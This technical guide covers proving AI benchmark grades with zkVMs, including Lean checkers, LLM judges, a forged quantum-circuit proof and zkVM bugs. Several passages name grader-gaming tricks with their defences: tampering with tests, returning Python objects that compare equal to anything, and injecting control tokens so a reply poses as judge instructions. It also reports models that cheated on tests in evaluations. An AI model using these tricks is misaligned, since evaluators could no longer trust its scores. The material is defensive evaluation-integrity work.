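| SP1 Turbo, 2025 | 1 H100 GPU | Fibonacci numbers | 3.45 MHz |
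| RISC Zero, 2025 | 1 H100 GPU | Fibonacci numbers | 1.1 MHz |

The OpenVM figures are from *Proving Ethereum in Real Time with OpenVM 2.0* (Sun, 2026) and *Faster Real-Time Proving with OpenVM 2.0 Beta* (Sun, 2026). The other three figures are from ZKsync, the developer of Airbender, and exclude the time to combine the pieces of a proof. CoreMark is a standard test program for small processors, so it probably resembles a test runner more closely than a Fibonacci calculation does.

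These numbers don't give a fair ranking. Hulek, Peresini and Homoliak (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Contract-Validated Benchmarking of Zero-Knowledge Proving Systems*, warn that published benchmarks often compare systems using different workloads, kinds of proof and hardware. Newer versions have also appeared. Sun (2026), in *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs*, reports that OpenVM 2.1 Preview proves Ethereum blocks about 1.7 times as fast as version 2.0, although the company advises against using the preview in production.

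Prices are easier to find for proving networks, where outside operators generate proofs for a fee. Boundless reports a median price of $0.04 per billion cycles. Succinct, the company behind SP1, charges a base fee plus a fee per unit of work, and operators bid for every job, according to its *FAQ*.

The cycle counts below for the guest in the days-and-hours task are illustrative assumptions, because no one has published measurements for this kind of grader.

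| Step | Assumption | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Start the interpreter | Load the basic Python modules | 100 million |
| Prepare the input | Check the hashes, then read the reply and tests | 10 million |
| Run 20 tests | 10,000 Python operations per test, 200 cycles per operation | 40 million |
| Total | | 150 million |

At 19.4 MHz, one RTX 5090 proves the task's 150 million cycles in 7.7 seconds. At Boundless's median price, the proof costs $0.006. If all 200 coding tasks were like this one, they would total 30 billion cycles, which would take 26 minutes to prove on one GPU or cost $1.20 on Boundless. At the 1.1 MHz that ZKsync measured for RISC Zero, the same work would take 7.6 hours.

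Solutions that loop endlessly can easily cost more than everything else combined. If the limit is equivalent to 2 billion cycles and 20 of the 84 failed tasks reach it, each of those 20 takes 103 seconds and costs 8 cents. The total for the 200 tasks then rises to 67 billion cycles, or 58 minutes and $2.68. A lower limit saves money but fails more solutions that are correct but slow.

Starting the interpreter takes two-thirds of the cycles in the example. The auditor can avoid most of those cycles by saving the interpreter's memory after start-up and building the guest from that copy. In RISC Zero, the program identifier also covers the guest's initial data, so the prover can't alter the copy. Running all 200 tasks in one session would save start-up time too, but the guest would have to restore the original memory after every task, or one reply could affect the grading of the next.

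Compiler settings also affect proving time. Gassmann and colleagues ran 58 programs in RISC Zero and SP1 and found that the compiler's standard optimisation levels improved proving times by an average of 55.5% and 51.1% respectively. In RISC Zero, the first use of a block of memory takes about 1,130 cycles on average and later accesses take one, so an interpreter that spreads its data over many blocks can add many cycles. Optimisation changes the compiled program and therefore its identifier, so the auditor has to finish optimising before publishing the identifier.

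The fixed overhead includes converting the finished proof into a much smaller one. On Succinct's network this takes about 6 seconds with a proof system called Groth16, or about 70 seconds with PLONK. If the developer combined the proofs for all 200 tasks first, one conversion would be enough.

A proving network may be unsuitable for a secret test, even if it is cheap. Its operator has to run the guest program to produce the execution trace, and so receives the code the model wrote and the hidden tests. The developer can keep both private by generating the proof on its own GPUs.

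### Single functions and whole repositories

The calculation applies to benchmarks such as HumanEval, in which the model writes one function or a short program and the tests call it directly. The guest needs an interpreter, a few standard modules and the tests. A failing reply can affect little beyond its own memory.

Tasks such as those in SWE-bench Verified, where a model repairs real software, need a much more complete environment. Their tests may install packages, start other programs, write temporary files and load libraries compiled for a particular processor. They normally run in a container, a packaged copy of a Linux environment. To prove such a test faithfully, the guest would have to emulate much of Linux and the programs that run on it. These environments are hard to run even on ordinary computers, and OpenAI had to omit some tasks as a result.

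The amount of computation is a second obstacle. A test suite that runs for ten minutes on one processor core at 3 billion instructions per second executes 1.8 trillion instructions, not counting any added by emulation. Proving them at 19.4 MHz would take 26 hours on one GPU and cost about $72 at Boundless's price. With 64 GPUs at 964 MHz, the proof would take 31 minutes. A suite of this size might also exceed the Succinct network's limit of 1 trillion units of work per request.

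Repository-level tasks usually let the model run commands while it works, so it sees the output of one command before choosing the next. The statement for the 500-item test assumes the reply depends only on the weights, the item and the settings. For an interactive task, the prover would also have to prove that each command produced the output the model received, and that the model received the outputs in the right order. Otherwise, the developer could insert a helpful error message or the solution into the model's input.

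Some repository tasks can be reduced to the changed function and a few tests that need no operating system, but this makes the task easier, because the model no longer has to find the right place in a large program. For the full task, a trusted execution environment is currently more practical because it can run the original container. If the tests and the model's changes can be made public after the evaluation, verifiers can run the container themselves.

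### Use a proof checker as the grader

Formal mathematics is better suited to a zkVM. A proof checker reads a finite file and accepts or rejects it, and needs no clock, network or random numbers. In Lean, the statement of a theorem is a type, as in a programming language, and a proof is a program of that type. The checker therefore only has to check types. Wang and colleagues, four students at MIT, write the claim they prove as follows, where T is the theorem and p is the secret proof:

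there exists p such that typecheck(T, p) = true

zkPi, an earlier project by Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh at Stanford, used hand-designed circuits for this purpose. According to Wang and colleagues, zkPi covers only part of Lean. It leaves out quotient types, which treat different objects as equal (such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4), and η-reduction, a rule that treats a function as equal to another that only applies it.

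Wang and colleagues' own small checker, microLean, has similar limits. Its reference version is only about 100 lines long, but it can't check ordinary Lean proofs, which use features it lacks. Lurk, the language the team used to prove microLean's runs, also kept crashing on more complicated proofs, and the team could not generate a zero-knowledge proof for the irrationality of √2.

Their other system, macroLean, runs an existing Lean checker written in Rust inside SP1. They removed the checker's printing functions and support for parallel checking, and replaced its configuration file with fixed settings. The host exports the Lean proof and its dependencies, converts them into a compact binary file and passes it to the guest. SP1 then proves that the checker accepted the file. A second proof system, PLONK, turns this proof into a short zero-knowledge proof.

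| Theorem | Lean alone | microLean, zero-knowledge | macroLean, not zero-knowledge | macroLean, zero-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three negations imply one | 1.2 ms | 3.4 s | 11.9 s | 909 s |
| n + 0 = 0 + n | 2.3 ms | 17.4 s | 105 s | 1,144 s |
| n + m = m + n | 2.6 ms | 66.9 s | 120 s | 957 s |

For the last theorem, the commutativity of addition, proving the check took about 46,000 times as long as running it. The final zero-knowledge proof was 4 KB long, and verifying it took 276 ms. Lean checks the original proof in 2.6 ms, so a verifier who is allowed to see the model's proof should run Lean instead.

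Much of the reported time is avoidable. The zero-knowledge step added between 14 and 17 minutes to each theorem, because it uses a circuit of 27.6 million constraints whose size doesn't depend on the theorem. Succinct reports about 70 seconds for the same kind of step on its network, which would cut the total for commutativity to about three minutes. For longer proofs, most of the time will go to proving the checker's run, which takes longer as the proof grows. Wang and colleagues met no obstacle to larger theorems apart from very slow performance.

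An earlier experiment used Metamath, a formal language with a deliberately simple checker. In *Running a Metamath Checker inside a zkVM*, Bailey ran an existing Rust checker in RISC Zero. At the time, the memory needed for a proof grew with the length of the trace, so the system could handle only files of a few hundred lines. Splitting the trace avoids this limit.

### Fix the theorem, the axioms and the definitions

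The verifier needs to know which theorem the checker accepted, because a developer could otherwise prove that n + 0 = 0 + n and present the result as a proof of n + m = m + n. macroLean guards against this by publishing a hash of the checker's input, along with a value that represents the theorem's statement. If the theorems are secret, as in a private test, the guest has to compare the statement with the auditor's commitment to the items instead.

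The axioms, which a proof may assume without justification, need the same protection. Bailey's example has two: (1) if t = r and t = s, then r = s, and (2) t + 0 = t. Metamath can prove t = t from these. If the prover could add a third axiom, it could add the theorem that the model was asked to prove, and the proof would be one line long. Bailey therefore makes the list of axioms part of the public statement.

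Most mathematics in Lean relies on three standard axioms. The placeholder `sorry` lets an author leave a gap in a proof, which Lean records as a further axiom. The auditor should write the permitted axioms into the guest, so that the program identifier fixes them, and make the guest return 0 if the proof depends on any other axiom. macroLean's three public values are the two described above and the number of declarations in the file. They don't include the axioms, so a verifier has to inspect the guest's settings to find them.

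Changing a definition can change the meaning of a theorem without changing its wording. If the prover could redefine "prime" so that no number was prime, any statement beginning "for every prime number" would be trivially true. The committed statement therefore has to include every definition it uses, and every definition that those definitions use.

For a test score, the model must also have written the proof. Wang and colleagues prove only that a valid p exists, and a human mathematician could have written it. The hash of the checker's input doesn't show that the model wrote p, because models usually write Lean as a script of short commands, called tactics, which Lean's elaborator expands into the full proof that the checker reads. macroLean runs the elaborator on the host, outside the cryptographic proof. To link the grade to C_Y, the guest would also have to run the elaborator, which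 is a much larger program than the checker and would need many more cycles. The model could avoid the elaborator by writing the full proof itself, but such proofs are long and tedious to write, so the test would measure a different skill.

Running the elaborator in the guest would also make failures provable. The statement "there exists p" can't express a mark of 0, because a script can fail even when a valid proof exists. The grader has to run on the script the model wrote and return 0 if the elaborator reports an error, the checker rejects the result, or either reaches its step limit.

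## Check that the grading program cannot be made to report a false pass

If a bug makes the grading program return 1 for a wrong answer, the zkVM still produces a valid proof that the program returned 1. In April 2026 a security firm used bugs of this kind to forge a proof. The case closely resembles a graded coding task, with a secret submission, a public grader and thousands of tests, though the submission was a circuit for a quantum computer rather than code from a language model.

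### Google's proof about a secret circuit

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects Bitcoin and much of the traffic on the web. A large enough quantum computer could break it with Shor's algorithm. How large depends on the circuit, which is the sequence of quantum operations the computer carries out. In March 2026 Google announced two circuits that needed far fewer resources than earlier published designs. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) kept the circuits secret to avoid helping attackers and published SP1 proofs about them instead.

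The proofs cover point addition, the main building block of the attack, on the curve that Bitcoin uses. They limit the number of qubits, which are the computer's memory, and of Toffoli gates, which are its most expensive operations. An ordinary computer can simulate circuits of this type on one input at a time, so a guest program could grade them. The guest does the following:

1. It hashes the secret circuit and publishes the hash with the claimed limits.
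2. It derives 9,024 test inputs from the circuit's bytes.
3. It simulates the circuit on every input, compares the results with correct point addition, and counts the Toffoli gates.
4. It stops without a valid result if any answer is wrong or the circuit exceeds a limit.

The proof does not cover the number of gates in the whole attack, so a verifier needs other grounds for accepting the formula that Babbush and colleagues use to calculate it. The formula has 28 point additions, each of which needs another 196,608 Toffoli gates to look up values in a table. For the circuit with the fewest qubits, which uses 2,700,000 gates per point addition, the total is 28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608), or about 81 million gates, within the 90 million that they report.

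### Derive the tests from the submission

Google's guest program chooses the 9,024 test inputs by feeding the circuit's bytes into SHAKE256, a hash function with output of any length. A fixed public list of tests would have proved very little, because a secret circuit could store all the answers without anyone noticing. With the hash, adding a stored answer changes the circuit's bytes and therefore replaces all the tests.

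Suppose a circuit is wrong on a fraction e of all inputs. It passes one random test with probability 1 − e and n independent tests with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is more than 1%, the probability of passing all the tests is at most

0.99⁹⁰²⁴ = 2^(9,024 × log₂ 0.99) ≈ 2^(−130.8),

which is below 2⁻¹³⁰. The probability has to be this small because a dishonest prover can try again. Adding two operations that cancel each other out leaves the circuit's function unchanged but produces new tests. Even after 2⁸⁰ such attempts, the chance of success would be below 2⁻⁵⁰.

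The guarantee is much weaker for rarer errors. A circuit that is wrong on 0.1% of inputs passes about once in 8,300 attempts, so a prover who keeps trying could find a version that passes. That would be a problem for software that has to be right every time, but it isn't for Shor's algorithm, which fails at most 1% of the time if 1% of the points are wrong.

The same method could strengthen the coding tasks in the 500-item test. For the function that converts days and hours into minutes, the guest would choose random inputs and compute the expected results with a reference solution. The committed weights, items and seed allow only one reply, so the developer cannot retry and far fewer tests are enough. A function that is wrong on 1% of inputs has a 1% chance of passing 459 tests. At the 2 million cycles per test assumed earlier, the task would take about 1 billion cycles, or 53 seconds on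 one RTX 5090. With 9,024 tests it would take about 16 minutes.

The seed for these tests can be Hash(a‖i‖t₁…tₙ), which depends only on the auditor's secret number a, the item number i and the reply's tokens t₁…tₙ. It must not come from C_Y, the commitment to the reply, because the developer chooses the random value r inside C_Y and could try different values until the tests gave the desired mark.

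Random inputs also tend to miss special cases. If the number of days ranges from 0 to 9,999, a function that fails only for zero days is wrong on 0.01% of inputs, and 459 tests would find the error less than 5% of the time. The auditor should add tests for such cases and keep them hidden until the developer has committed to the weights.

### How Trail of Bits forged a better result

About two weeks after Google's announcement, a proof of an apparently better quantum circuit appeared, and it verified under the same key as Google's own proofs. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the security firm made the proof by finding inputs that caused the guest to report false figures, without having a new circuit.

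| Proved upper limit | Google, fewest gates | Google, fewest qubits | Forged proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 17,000,000 | 17,000,000 | 8,300,000 |
| Qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates | 2,100,000 | 2,700,000 | 0 |

The forged circuit actually executed 5,980,691 Toffoli gates, more than twice as many as either of Google's. A flaw in how the guest read its input hid them. Each operation in a circuit has a code from 0 to 17, but the guest loaded the circuit using a function that doesn't check whether the codes are valid. Trail of Bits presumes that Google skipped the checks to save cycles.

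The guest used each code twice, first to choose which counter to increase and then which operation to carry out. The compiler turned both choices into tables of addresses. A code above 17 made the processor read past the end of the first table and into the second, so it jumped directly to the operation without increasing the counter. The Rust source does not define what happens with an invalid code, so the firm had to find suitable codes by examining the compiled program.

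The other flaw was that the guest didn't require a Toffoli gate's three bits to be different. The gate flips a target bit if two control bits are both 1. If all three are the same bit q, the gate computes q XOR (q AND q), which is always 0, and so erases the bit. A quantum computer can't do this, because its gates have to be reversible. Erasing bits allowed the firm to build point addition from ordinary logic gates. The first version used 1,288 qubits, and a more compact method of modular division reduced this to 1,164.

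SP1 worked correctly and proved exactly what the guest had done. The hash of the circuit gave no protection either, because it shows which data the guest read but not whether the data were well formed. A grader for model-written code can fail in the same way. Even if the reply matches C_Y, a developer who found a bug in the guest could have trained the model to write text that triggers it.

Google patched the guest and published new proofs for the same circuits. The patch changed the verification key, but the forged proof still verifies under the old key, so verifiers have to stop accepting that key.

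Google's scientific claim survived the forgery, which showed that the original proofs were weak evidence but not that the circuits were fake. The same circuits passed the patched guest, and other researchers have since published designs with similar qubit and gate counts. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) describes one circuit with 1,192 qubits and about 2.4 million Toffoli gates and another with 1,446 qubits and about 1.9 million.

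*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports a circuit suitable for the full attack that uses 1,162 qubits and 1.68 million gates, produced in an open competition between people using AI agents. It gave the right answer on 99.809% of 100,000 random inputs. A circuit with that error rate would pass Google's 9,024 tests only about once in 31 million attempts. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) reports another circuit that made no errors on 100,000 new inputs and stays below Google's limits for its low-gate circuit.

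### Compiler bugs

A guest can also give a wrong mark even when its source code is correct, because the zkVM proves the execution of the compiled program, which may contain errors introduced by the compiler. *Proving the Wrong Program* collected 88 known bugs in the Rust compiler and LLVM, the compiler framework that Rust uses. Programs written to trigger these bugs gave wrong outputs in 48 cases on SP1 and 46 on Jolt, another zkVM.

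Real guests rarely contain the unusual code that triggers such a bug. The researchers built 13 guests from ten popular projects with and without each bug that had affected SP1. In 447 of the 552 combinations that compiled, the two versions were identical byte for byte. In the other 105, they had the same instructions in a different layout or gave the same outputs on every input the researchers tried.

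Someone who can contribute code to a guest can deliberately trigger a compiler bug. An AI agent did this in 11 of 20 projects, for about $40 per project. It wrote patches that looked like normal optimisations and were correct as source code, but that a faulty compiler would mistranslate. Four of its 12 successful patches led to wrong outputs. One of these made a photo editor report that it had darkened an image when it hadn't. The other eight, including a patch to Google's quantum-circuit guest, made the guest fail on valid input.

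This attack could reach a Python grader through its interpreter. RustPython is open source, so a developer who expected an auditor to use it could contribute the patch long before the evaluation. To detect this, *Proving the Wrong Program* recommends building each change both with the normal compiler and with one that includes recent fixes. Most fixes leave a guest unchanged, so a difference between the two builds is worth investigating.

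### Bugs in the zkVM and its verifier

The circuit that describes the zkVM's processor can be underconstrained, like the circuit for a regular expression. *ARGUZZ* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) presents a tool of the same name that searches for such errors. The tool combines two functions that should always give the same result into one program. It then alters the prover so that one instruction goes wrong, and checks whether the normal verifier still accepts the proof.

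Arguzz found eleven bugs in three of the six zkVMs tested. Three allowed proofs of false results, and eight could prevent valid runs. In RISC Zero, the tool produced a valid proof that dividing 7 by 5 leaves a remainder of 0. The missing check affected every instruction that used three registers. RISC Zero's system had already passed security audits, and the company paid a $50,000 reward for the discovery. A prover who knew of such a bug could change the result of a failing test without modifying the guest program.

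*Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) presents a later tool that tests cases that are easy to get wrong, such as division by zero or a number that crosses a byte boundary. It detected 25 of 37 known bugs, compared with 5 for Arguzz, and found 14 new ones, which the zkVMs' developers have patched. But it detected only 2 of 9 known bugs in SP1 and 1 of 5 in RISC Zero, so a clean result is weak evidence that either system is free of bugs.

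Takahashi, Jana and Yang (2026), in *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs*, test whether exactly one execution satisfies the equations for a given program and input. A grader's circuit has to meet the same condition so that the prover can't choose between two marks. They studied five zkVMs, including SP1, and found 11 new vulnerabilities, of which developers had confirmed six and fixed three by publication. A search that finishes without finding an error guarantees that there is none, but only within a limited range of inputs.

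Even with correct equations, the verifier can accept a false result if it draws its random numbers too early. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) describes six proof systems, including Jolt and Nexus, whose Fiat–Shamir hash left out some of the values being checked. In some systems, the omitted values included the program's public output. A prover could calculate the random numbers first and then solve for false values that satisfied the check. If the hash left out the public output, a developer could change the total from 325 to 400 after finishing the proof. Each repair took one or two lines of code, and all six systems had been repaired by March 2026.

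A flaw in the proof system can cost money even when the application is correct. In September 2026 the payment system Payy lost about $1.9 million to a forged withdrawal. According to *Proving the Wrong Program*, Payy's own circuit was correct, and the bug was in the proof system underneath it. That proof system belongs to Noir, the language Londhe and colleagues used for one version of their regular-expression circuits.

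Formal verification can rule out some of these errors. *Formal Verification of SP1 Hypercube* announced in October 2025 that Succinct and the security firm Nethermind had used Lean to verify the core of the newest SP1 design. Gunton (2026) explains in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that, for 62 types of instruction, the Lean proofs establish that any step the equations accept is correct. The proofs assume that the parts of the circuit exchange data correctly, that memory is consistent and that certain lookup tables are right.

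The Lean proofs also don't establish that every correct run is provable. Gunton describes a valid jump instruction that SP1 couldn't prove because its circuit omitted a rounding step. A bug like this can't create a false pass, but it can trigger the statement's fallback rule. zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast* mentions a more serious flaw that the firm's AI auditing tool found in OpenVM. It let a prover forge one kind of elliptic-curve check, and OpenVM 1.6.0 fixes it.

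### Tests that accept wrong code

The mark can be wrong even when every layer works correctly, because the tests may be too weak. If the only hidden test for the days-and-hours function checks that 1 day and 12 hours make 2160 minutes, many wrong functions will pass.

| What the function computes | 1 day, 12 hours | 0 days, 5 hours | 3 days, 0 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2160 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
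| days × 1,440 + 720 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| hours × 180 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Correct, but counts at most one day | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| days × 1,440 + hours × 60 | Pass | Pass | Pass |

A proof can't reveal this problem, because a wrong function that passes the committed tests does satisfy the statement. In 2025 and 2026, researchers who added tests to widely used coding benchmarks found that some solutions that had passed were wrong, in some cases enough of them to change how models ranked. If one in ten of the model's 116 passes in the 500-item test were wrong, the total score would fall from 65.0% to about 62.6%. Tests can also be too strict, as OpenAI found when it audited SWE-bench Verified.

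The auditor can measure how well the tests catch mistakes by introducing small errors into the reference solution, such as changing 60 to 61, ignoring the hours or swapping the two inputs. If a faulty version passes, the task needs another test. The auditor can also run several correct solutions written in different ways to see whether the tests are too strict.

### Code that interferes with its own tests

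In evaluations from 2025 and 2026, leading models sometimes tampered with tests or wrote code that recognised particular test cases. Some of these evaluations used tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. The rates of cheating varied widely between models and depended on how much of the tests a model could see or edit.

In the 500-item test, the model can't see or edit the tests while it writes its reply. The finished code still runs alongside them, and a developer could train a model to add the same trick to every answer. In Python, a function can return an object that has its own rule for equality:

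`class Same(int): __eq__ = lambda self, other: True`

If the function returns `Same(0)`, the comparison `result == 2160` is true. Writing `2160 == result` doesn't help, because Python tries the subclass's comparison method first. Several other tricks work against a careless test runner.

| What the submitted code does | Why the runner awards a pass | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the program with a success code | The runner treats a normal exit as a pass | Set the mark to 0 at the start and award 1 only after counting every test result |
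| Returns an object with its own equality rule | Python uses that rule in the comparison | Accept only plain numbers, strings and lists, and compare them outside Python |
| Replaces a function that the runner uses | Both run in the same interpreter | Write the runner in Rust, outside the interpreter |
| Searches memory for the expected result | The interpreter holds the whole test | Give the interpreter only the inputs |
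| Changes something that a later test uses | The tests share one session | Restore the interpreter's memory before each test |

An ordinary grader can run the submitted code in a separate process, and the operating system keeps their memory separate. A zkVM guest lacks this protection, and the interpreter and the test runner usually share memory. If the interpreter has a memory bug, the submitted code might be able to overwrite its own grade. SP1 has an optional form of memory protection, but according to Gunton, the Lean proofs about SP1 Hypercube assume that it is off.

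A safer design splits the work between two guests. The first runs the submitted code on the test inputs and publishes a commitment to the results. The second opens that commitment, compares the results with the expected ones and outputs the mark. The submitted code can't read the expected results or alter the mark, because neither is in the first guest. The second guest only compares values, so its proof should need few cycles.

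Lean has a similar weakness because a Lean file can define its own notation and tactics, which run while the elaborator processes the file. The guest should therefore take the finished proof from the elaborator and check it separately against the auditor's own copy of the theorem.

### A review procedure for the grading program

The order of these steps matters because any change to the source, its libraries or the compiler gives the guest a new identifier, which means repeating the later steps.

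1. **List every input that the developer can influence.** Include the model's reply, the length fields and any helper data from the host. Treat the reply as hostile even after its hash matches C_Y.
2. **Check how the guest reads its input.** It should reject unknown codes, wrong lengths and leftover bytes. Look for every place where the code turns off Rust's safety checks, and remove it unless someone can justify it in writing.
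3. **Write down the rules that valid data obey, and make the guest enforce them.** For a quantum circuit, one rule is that a gate's three bits must differ. For a coding task, one is that the number of test results must equal the number of tests.
4. **Separate the submitted code from the marking.** Use two guests if possible. Otherwise, keep the expected results and the mark outside the interpreter.
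5. **Test the tests.** Run faulty versions of each reference solution, an empty reply, a function that always returns the same value and several different correct solutions. Add random tests where a reference solution can compute the expected results.
6. **Attack the guest.** Submit the tricks from the table above and malformed input of every kind. For a dangerous-capability test, try to turn passes into failures too.
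7. **Let outsiders attack it.** Publish the source code and instructions for making proofs, and offer a reward. Trail of Bits found the flaws in Google's guest only because Google had released a well-documented simulator. If the grader is confidential, hire reviewers who work under a non-disclosure agreement.
8. **Build the guest with two compilers.** Use the planned version and one with recent fixes, and investigate any difference between the compiled programs. Check the planned version against the list of known bugs, and read recent contributions to the interpreter and other libraries.
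9. **Choose the version of the zkVM.** Read its security notices and audit reports, and find out which parts of that exact version have formal verification. Fix the verifier's version as well, because an old verifier may still accept proofs that a newer one rejects.
10. **Make complete proofs for a few replies whose marks are already known.** Include a pass, a failure, a crash and an endless loop. Alter the public mark in each proof and confirm that the verifier rejects it.
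11. **Publish the program identifier and commit to the grader.** Do this before the developer commits to the weights.
12. **Plan for a flaw that comes to light later.** The developer should keep the replies and the random values that open the commitments. If the auditor has to patch the guest, the auditor withdraws the old identifier and the developer proves the same replies again under the new one. A score that depended on the flaw will then change.

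## Commit a language-model judge and prove its verdicts

A language-model judge marks the 100 free-text answers in the example test, because no test suite or proof checker can. In one item, the model has to explain to a ten-year-old how to work out the number of minutes in a day and a half, and the judge passes or fails the explanation against a rubric. The judge's inference needs its own proof, and the statement being proved has to fix everything that can affect the verdict.

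### What defines a judge

With a judge, the grader in line 3 of the statement becomes a chain of four steps:

g = R(J(W_J, Tok(T(x, k, y)), d_J))

T is a template that combines the question x, the reference material k and the reply y into one prompt. Tok splits the prompt into tokens. J runs the judge with weights W_J and decoding settings d_J, and R extracts the mark from the judge's output. The table lists the parts the auditor must fix for the item above.

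| Part | Choice in the example | What a prover could do if it stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | An open model with 32 billion parameters | Switch to a more lenient model |
| Tokenizer | The one published with the judge | Split the reply in whatever way gets the better verdict |
| Prompt template | Instructions, question, rubric, reference answer, reply | Add "be generous" to the instructions |
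| Rubric | Right method, right result, words a child knows | Drop a criterion |
| Reference answer | An explanation written by the auditor | Substitute the model's own reply |
| Numerical precision | An integer version with fixed rounding rules and tables | Adjust the rounding until close cases pass |
| Decoding rule | Always the most likely token, up to 300 tokens | Rerun the judge until it passes the reply |
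| Verdict rule | The last PASS or FAIL in the text, or 0 if there is neither | Read "does not pass" as a pass |

If the judge samples its tokens at random, the statement must also fix the seed. Song's commitment to a served model covers most of the same list, including number formats, templates and hidden prompts. It also covers the program that restricts a model's output to a required format. An auditor could use that program to make every verdict readable.

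The tokenizer needs more care than the other parts. If the model and the judge have different tokenizers, the circuit has to convert the reply to text and then to the judge's tokens. Checking that the judge's tokens spell the same text is not enough. "2160" may be one token or four, and the judge may give a different verdict for each version, so a dishonest prover could try them all to find a favorable one. Running the judge's tokenizer in a zkVM prevents this. If both models have the same tokenizer, the auditor can instead specify that the judge reads the model's tokens unchanged.

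In that case the circuit must also reject control tokens, such as end-of-turn markers, inside the reply. Otherwise the reply could close its own part of the prompt and continue with text that looks like the auditor's instructions.

### A score, a single token or a written assessment

A judge can express its verdict in three ways, and they differ in what the circuit has to prove.

A reward model scores a question and reply with a single number. It runs once over the text and multiplies the last token's final internal vector by a list of weights called the reward head. The model generates no text, so the circuit doesn't have to compare possible next words. However, a reward model normally takes no rubric as input, so its standards come from its training. The statement also needs a rule that turns the number into a mark. A fixed threshold adds one range check to the circuit. If the reply instead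 has to score at least as high as the reference answer, the prover has to run the reward model twice per item.

For a one-token verdict, the prompt contains the rubric and ends where the judge should write PASS or FAIL. The circuit compares the logits of the two words, as it would compare those of the answer letters in a multiple-choice question. The auditor has to choose verdict words that are single tokens in the judge's vocabulary.

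A judge can also write an assessment before its verdict. The circuit then has to check every token the judge wrote, the point where it stopped, and the extraction of the verdict from the text. The extraction rule can be a small automaton like the ones for regular expressions.

Suppose the question and reply take up 500 tokens, the rest of the judge's prompt 300, and a written assessment another 300.

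| Design | Token positions to prove | Work after the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 500 | One dot product and a comparison with the threshold |
| One-token verdict | 800 | A comparison of two logits |
| Assessment, then verdict | 1,099 | 300 choices from the whole vocabulary, the stopping rule and the verdict rule |

The judge writes the assessment in 300 separate steps, but the assessment adds only 37% to the number of positions. An 8,000-token assessment would bring the total to 8,799 positions, 11 times as many as the one-token verdict requires.

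### Check a finished assessment in one pass

A language model writes one token at a time because each token depends on the earlier ones, but all the tokens are known by the time the prover starts. In the transformers behind most language models, the computation at each position uses only that position and earlier ones. The prover can therefore run the judge once over the prompt and the assessment together and get the same logits at each position as when the judge was writing.

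Solberg uses this in Sable. For a prompt of P tokens and an output of G tokens, the proof covers P + G − 1 positions, because the judge never reads its own last token. Suppose the prompt ends with "Assessment:" and the judge writes "Correct method. PASS" and stops. If each word and the full stop are one token, the circuit makes five checks:

| Last token read | Token that must have the highest logit |
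|---|---|
| Assessment: | Correct |
| Correct | method |
| method | . |
| . | PASS |
| PASS | The stop token |

Under the greedy rule, the judge always chooses the token with the highest logit, so the first row determines the first token. Given that token, the second row determines the next, and so on. Only one assessment can therefore pass all five checks. A developer who replaced "PASS" with "FAIL" would fail the fourth check, and one who replaced the whole text with a plausible negative assessment would fail the first.

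For each written token, Sable's circuit subtracts every other logit from the chosen one and checks that the result is not negative. If two tokens tie, the one with the lower token number wins, so the prover cannot choose between them. With a vocabulary of 152,064 entries, 300 tokens need about 46 million comparisons, which is less than 1% of the lookups for the whole pass.

### How to prove a transformer

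A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes the embeddings through a series of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026), short for "verifiable reward-model-as-a-service", proves these steps for reward models. It uses sumcheck for the matrix products, lookup tables for other functions, and openings that connect both to the committed weights.

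Sumcheck is a protocol for proving the value of a long sum without making the verifier add it up. We can illustrate it with the toy model, which has the input (3, 5), the secret weights (2, 5) and a field of size 97. The model's output is 3 × 2 + 5 × 5 = 31.

1. The prover writes the input as a(k) = 3 + 2k and the weights as b(k) = 2 + 3k. Setting k to 0 or 1 gives the original numbers. The output is therefore g(0) + g(1), where g(k) = a(k) · b(k) = 6 + 13k + 6k².
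2. The prover sends the coefficients of g, and the verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 31.
3. The verifier picks a random value, say k = 4, and calculates g(4) = 154, which leaves a remainder of 57 when divided by 97.
4. The verifier checks that a(4) · b(4) gives the same result. Here a(4) is 11 and b(4) is 14, and 11 × 14 is again 154.

A prover who claimed an output of 36 would have to send a different polynomial in step 2, such as 6 + 13k + 11k². At k = 4 this gives 234, or 40 in the field, so the check in step 4 fails. A false polynomial can pass at no more than two of the about 2²⁵⁴ values of k in the field that VRMaaS uses.

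Each round halves the number of terms in the sum, so a dot product of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. For a whole matrix product, the verifier first uses random points to combine all the entries of the result into one sum. VRMaaS also uses random coefficients to combine multiplications of the same shape into one equation, and proves them together. If any of them is wrong, the combined equation almost certainly fails.

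Sumcheck can't handle functions such as exponentials or square roots, so VRMaaS looks up their values in public tables. It breaks softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, into small steps. For two scores that differ by 1, the table might give 1,000 for the larger and 368 for the smaller, because e⁻¹ is about 0.368. The circuit adds these values to get 1,368, looks up the reciprocal and multiplies each value by it, which gives attention weights of 0.731 and 0.269. Range checks confirm that the prover rounded correctly at each step.

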